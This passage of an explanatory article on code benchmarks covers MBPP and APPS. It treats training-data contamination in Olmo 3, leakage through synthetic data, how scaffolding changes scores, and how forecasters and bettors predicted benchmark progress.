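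They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They turned all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each MBPP problem, they took 100 of the closest examples from each of five datasets and used a Gemini model to check whether each was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the examples marked as duplicates.

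The finding that every problem has a duplicate depends partly on how many candidates the judge examined. On pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, it would have a more than 99% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of 100 non-duplicates. The second check should have removed many of these errors. About 90% of the problems had a duplicate even when the researchers looked only at the closest match, so the true share is probably very high, even if it isn't 100%.

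Standard filters miss almost all of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced several, including those used for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Olmo 3, and together the filters removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. Most such filters look for shared strings of text.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split MBPP in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on one half. They used either exact copies of the problems or versions in which Claude Opus 4.5 had reworded the tasks and written alternative solutions. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on HumanEval.

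| Fine-tuning data | MBPP half used in training | Other half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar examples that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The study gives one starting score for MBPP and uses it for both halves.)

Training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, as expected from memorisation. Training on reworded duplicates helped about equally on both halves, so removing only the leaked problems from a test would not remove the whole effect. But each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the 7-point gain on the unused half could be partly chance.

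The largest gain was on HumanEval, a different benchmark, which weakens the case that the model learned only a trick specific to MBPP. The model may have become better at writing short Python functions in general, perhaps because the alternative solutions came from a stronger model. It had also already trained on duplicates of MBPP, so its score before the experiment is not a clean baseline.

The researchers also estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They tested the effect of this rate on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they had searched. On puzzles they had not trained on, three models given duplicates at this rate scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. A realistic rate of duplicates can therefore change scores considerably, but the size of the effect on MBPP is unknown.

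A developer who wants a model to write common short functions may not care if it has seen many versions of them in training. But this matters when an MBPP score is used to judge how the model handles unfamiliar problems, because MBPP may contain few of those.

It is also unclear whether a very simple task can meaningfully leak. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) presents a detector that labels a pair of tasks as functionally identical, nearly identical, alike only in their logic, or unrelated. For example, finding the largest number in a list is nearly identical to finding that number and its position. The detector rewrites task descriptions in a common style, discards pairs with distant embeddings and uses a language model to label the rest. It then drops pairs in which either task is trivial, roughly meaning that a single built-in function would solve it. This step removed 18.6% of the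 flagged pairs.

On 540 hand-labelled pairs, TRACER found 91% of the overlapping ones, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were correct. A version of the program-matching method used by Riddell and colleagues found 57%, and 76% of the pairs it flagged were correct. However, the test also counted tasks that shared only their logic as contaminated, which program matching was not meant to find. TRACER did worse on MBPP when the training data consisted of tasks that a model had repeatedly rewritten.

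### Leaks through synthetic data

Such rewritten tasks are now common in training data. Developers often have a model invent programming tasks and solve them, then keep the solutions that pass model-written tests. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues argue that this can bring benchmark problems into training even when nobody has copied them. They found tasks that closely resemble those in MBPP and HumanEval in evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 synthetic examples. Adding this set to one model's fine-tuning data raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%.

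This may have happened without copying, because the number of short, self-contained programming exercises is limited and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them by chance. The paper also notes that developers who repeatedly choose the version of a model with the best MBPP score are selecting partly for success on those particular problems, even if the model never trained on them.

As a replacement, the researchers released LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems). Annotators with competitive programming experience wrote 161 new problems that a strong model could not solve, and reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals. The evol-instruct data did not raise the model's score on LBPP. This fits the idea that the gains on the older benchmarks were narrow, but LBPP's problems are also harder, so a small general improvement might not show up.

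Some models ranked differently on the new problems. Qwen1.5 72B scored 53% on MBPP and 20% on LBPP, while Claude 2 scored 39% and 34%. Contamination could cause this reversal, but so could differences in how well the models follow MBPP's answer format. Overall, scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated. LBPP is also public, and its creators expected it to leak into training data eventually.

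### What is known about APPS

The APPS problems came from public websites, so a model could have trained on them and their solutions without seeing the dataset itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation did not explain their results, because a model that had memorised solutions should do equally well at every difficulty level, but GPT-Neo's scores fell as the problems got harder.

That argument assumes that solutions at every level are equally common online and equally easy to memorise. But solutions to hard problems tend to be longer. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's data for 468 problems from Codeforces, one of the sites APPS draws on, and found duplicates of 76% of them, with easier problems more likely to have one. The scores of a model that relied partly on memory could therefore also fall from the introductory to the competition level.

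The effect of leaks is harder to measure in contest problems than in MBPP. If easy problems leak more often, removing the leaked ones leaves a harder test, and a model's score would fall even if it had memorised nothing. A fair estimate requires comparing leaked and unleaked problems of similar difficulty, or including a model that has seen neither.

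## Forecasts about the benchmarks and the scores that followed

Leaks also complicate forecasts, because they can raise a score without a matching rise in ability. Even so, forecasters adopted APPS within weeks of its release. Hendrycks and colleagues had offered it as a source of "foresight" about future models, and thought that solving it with a reasonable amount of computing power might take new architectures or algorithms. Neither paper gave a date, but Austin and colleagues were more optimistic about MBPP. Their scores were still climbing steadily at the largest model size, which suggested that bigger models would do better.

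Progress in code generation had already surprised forecasters. In 2016, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, posted the question *When will programs write programs for us*, and 170 people made predictions. The median date was November 2026, with a 75% probability that it would happen after March 2023. Metaculus settled the question at 7 July 2021, probably because OpenAI posted its Codex paper that day.

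### Predicting the next score

In August 2022, Metaculus opened a question on the best top-1 accuracy that models would reach on the introductory APPS problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. For top-1 accuracy, the model submits one program per problem. Only six people forecast the 2022 score, and seven forecast the 2023 score.

| Year | Lower quartile | Median forecast | Upper quartile | Recorded result |
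|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% | 7.08% |
| 2023 | 32.9% | 42.5% | 54.6% | 54.5% |

By these figures, the forecasters overestimated the 2022 score and underestimated the 2023 score, but both scores fell just inside the middle half of the forecast.

But the 2022 result looks too low. It probably comes from CodeRL, the Salesforce system that used test results as a reward. The CodeT paper, which also came out that July, reports up to 34.6% for Codex on the same level. Whoever settled the question may have missed that paper or excluded it. By the best published score, the forecasters underestimated progress in 2022 too.

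The 54.5% that Metaculus recorded for 2023 probably comes from *CodeChain* (2023), which describes a method for improving GPT-3.5's programs. The model first writes many programs built from small functions. CodeChain groups similar functions, picks a typical one from each group, and asks the model to write the program again, drawing on these. It can repeat this for several rounds. The final score counts one program per problem, but the model writes many others first, so the result is not comparable with GPT-Neo's 3.9% in 2021.

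The question closed in September 2025 with 43 forecasters across all four years. As of June 2026, it had still not been resolved.

### One model, three scores

GPT-4's results show how much an APPS score depends on the set-up. Inspect Evals' *APPS* documents a version of the test in a collection run by the UK's AI Security Institute. That version gives the model one worked example, limits its answer to 1,500 tokens by default, and stops grading a program after 120 seconds. GPT-4 solved 58% of introductory problems, 30% of interview problems and 16% of competition problems.

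The same page lists two other results for GPT-4 at interview level. Li and colleagues reported 13.75% in a 2024 paper but didn't specify the model version or the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues reported 54% in a paper on AI control, using the same version that Inspect Evals tested. The maintainers attribute the higher score to the paper's elaborate scaffolding, the software that manages a model's attempts.

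Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Inspect Evals used only 50 random problems per level, so the 95% confidence interval for its 30% score is wide, from 17.4% to 42.6%, but both of the other scores fall outside it.

Scaffolding also accounts for the highest interview-level score in recent work. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) compares GPT-4o alone with GPT-4o inside a system of cooperating agents.

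| GPT-4o on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 63.8% | 43.5% | 17.4% |
| In the multi-agent system | 92.1% | 77.5% | 38.0% |

The scores for GPT-4o alone are consistent with 30 of 47, 20 of 46 and 8 of 46 problems, so the samples were probably small. If so, the 43.5% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. But the gain at interview level is 34 points, with the same model in both rows. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore partly right that progress would need better methods as well as more computing power, but these methods are procedures built around an existing model, not a new architecture.

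Newer models do not always score higher. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a paper on estimating how likely generated code is to be wrong, tested five open models on their own. The best, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 61.2% of introductory problems and 31.5% of interview problems, both lower than GPT-4o's scores on its own. The papers may have used different problems and prompts, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at programming.

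These figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o. Researchers now use APPS mainly to compare methods. *MAS-OPD* (2026), for example, uses it alongside newer coding benchmarks to evaluate a way of training teams of agents.

### MBPP near its ceiling

By 2025 the best models solved more than 90% of MBPP tasks on the first attempt, compared with about 17% for Google's largest model in 2021. That is close to saturation, the point where top scores are too near the maximum to tell models apart.

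A score of 90% on MBPP's 500 test tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a 2-point difference between two models can easily be due to chance. The six known bugs among the 427 edited tasks can also account for a larger share of errors as scores approach 100%. If all six cause failures, they account for 14% of the roughly 43 failures of a model that scores 90%, and nearly half of the roughly 13 failures of a model that scores 97%.

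Adding tests can lower the scores again. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* lists GPT-4 as solving 68.3% of MBPP but only 52.2% of MBPP-ET, a version with extra test cases. The lower score leaves more room for improvement, although some of the new failures may come from errors in the added tests, as happened with MBPP+.

Low scores on the original tests also still appear, and they can be misleading. In *Code Is More Than Text*, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 94.5% of HumanEval but only 56% of MBPP. The 2022 Codex model scored 58.1% on the edited version of MBPP, but Qwen3-Coder is unlikely to be worse than Codex at writing short Python functions. The other four models also scored between 52% and 58%, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered all the scores. The prompt may have left out the asserts, and therefore the function names.

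### Waiting for 80%

Forecasters can also predict when a model will reach a given score. An older Metaculus question, opened in June 2021, a month after the release of APPS, asks when a model will exceed 80% strict accuracy on the competition-level problems with one attempt each. In July 2025, the median of 140 forecasters was 5 April 2027. A quarter of the probability was on dates up to 21 July 2025, although the question was still open. Some of those forecasts may have been old, and others may have allowed for the possibility that a model had already passed 80% without anyone publishing the result.

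That September, AI systems tackled the problems from the ICPC World Finals, the leading contest for university teams. Hendrycks and colleagues had named this family of contests as an example of competition-level difficulty. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Google's system solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five hours that human teams get, while OpenAI's got 11 right with its first submission. OpenAI's system could run code while it worked but had no internet access.

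Twelve problems are a small sample, and neither company worked under APPS rules. But the problems were new, so the systems could not have memorised the solutions, and hidden tests decided the results. These results are better evidence of skill at contest programming than a high score on APPS would have been. The forecast hardly moved, with a median in October of 26 May 2027, seven weeks later than in July, according to the list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024* (2024).

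This is probably because the question depends on someone running APPS and publishing the score. A laboratory whose system can solve new World Finals problems gains little from running a 2021 test with known faults. The forecast therefore depends on what researchers choose to measure as well as on what models can do.

Faults in the tests can shift the date when a model reaches 80% in either direction. Problems with only two test cases let wrong programs pass, which makes 80% easier to reach. Other problems may reject correct programs, for example if several answers are valid and the grader accepts only one. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had no such problems, because its tests came from websites with many users who would have noticed. This assumption is reasonable for the websites' own graders, but scraping and converting the tests could introduce new errors. If more than a fifth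 of the competition problems rejected correct programs, even a perfect programmer could not reach 80%.

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could reliably wash dishes, and the same threshold of 80% on competition-level APPS. The pair staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet, and $500 against $1,500 on a version that ran to 2030.

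Both men conceded in 2023, years before the deadlines, because AI in general was advancing quickly, not because a model had reached 80% on APPS. Barnett later judged that almost all of the milestones had been poorly chosen. On APPS, he had missed the AlphaCode researchers' finding that programs could pass every test and still be wrong.

The terms of the bet also excluded results from models that had trained on any of the test examples. This rule was sensible but would have been hard to apply, because most developers don't publish their training data. The one study of Olmo 3 found duplicates in the training data for 76% of the Codeforces problems it sampled, so a strict reading of the rule would have disqualified almost every model trained on the web.

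Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores can be accurate when many people run the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
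| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

(A new OpenAI model raised the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was open.)

The largest error was on Cybench, and the forecasters' explanations suggest that it again came partly from misjudging what laboratories would publish. Many expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny, but the laboratories were less reluctant than expected.

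### APPS in forecasts of general AI

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI contain an APPS threshold. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced* had about 1,900 forecasters and a median of 15 April 2030 on 6 December 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the criteria. A single system must do all of the following:

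- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it as a machine
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large question-and-answer benchmark, and 90% on average
- reach 90% strict accuracy on interview-level APPS problems with one attempt each

The date depends on when a system meets all four criteria, and the chance of that happening by a given year is at most the chance of meeting the least likely one. Suppose each criterion had a 50% chance of being met by 2030. The chance of meeting all four by then would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if they were independent, and 50% if they were always met together. The actual chance is probably between the two, since progress in one area tends to come with progress in others.

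April 2030 is therefore not a forecast for APPS. If forecasters expect the model car to take longest, a model could score above 90% on APPS tomorrow without changing the date.

This question can still be resolved despite the lack of published scores, possibly without anyone running APPS. It can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

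The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 defined advanced AI with a similar list, but without a robot task. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, the definition combined a Turing test, question answering, "high competency" on interview-level APPS, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

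| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

These forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the participants have not updated them. The tournament's first results suggest that the forecast dates are too late. On four AI questions with known answers, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%, according to a review by the Forecasting Research Institute. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

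The group with the later median date for advanced AI was also more surprised by progress on benchmarks. None of the four questions was about APPS, so the answers don't show whether the participants misjudged programming in particular.

### Short problems and professional work

Solving APPS would not show that a model can do a programmer's job. A contest problem comes with a complete specification, can be solved in one file, and has tests that show within seconds whether the program works. Professional programmers often have to decide what to build, connect it to other software, and judge for themselves whether it is good enough.

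*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on building whole web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 82% on the easiest third of the tasks and 13% on the hardest. The benchmark ranks difficulty by how the models scored, so some of that drop is guaranteed. Comparing types of task is more informative. The same model scored 71% on applications that needed no outside services and 30% on those that had to both send email and take payments through Stripe. The average across all 16 models was 34% on the first type and 13% on the second.

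Short tasks can be difficult too if they resemble everyday work. *DevBench* (2026) measures how well models complete code in six programming languages, with tasks informed by how developers use such tools. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 43.3%. The leading models did best when there was little surrounding code, at 46% to 54%, and worst at translating between code and plain language, at 29% to 32%. The tasks are deliberately hard, so the scores don't mean that models fail at more than half of a developer's ordinary requests.

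Economic results can also exceed forecasts. Participants in the 2025 survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but according to Epoch AI it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models very useful even though they still failed many realistic tests.
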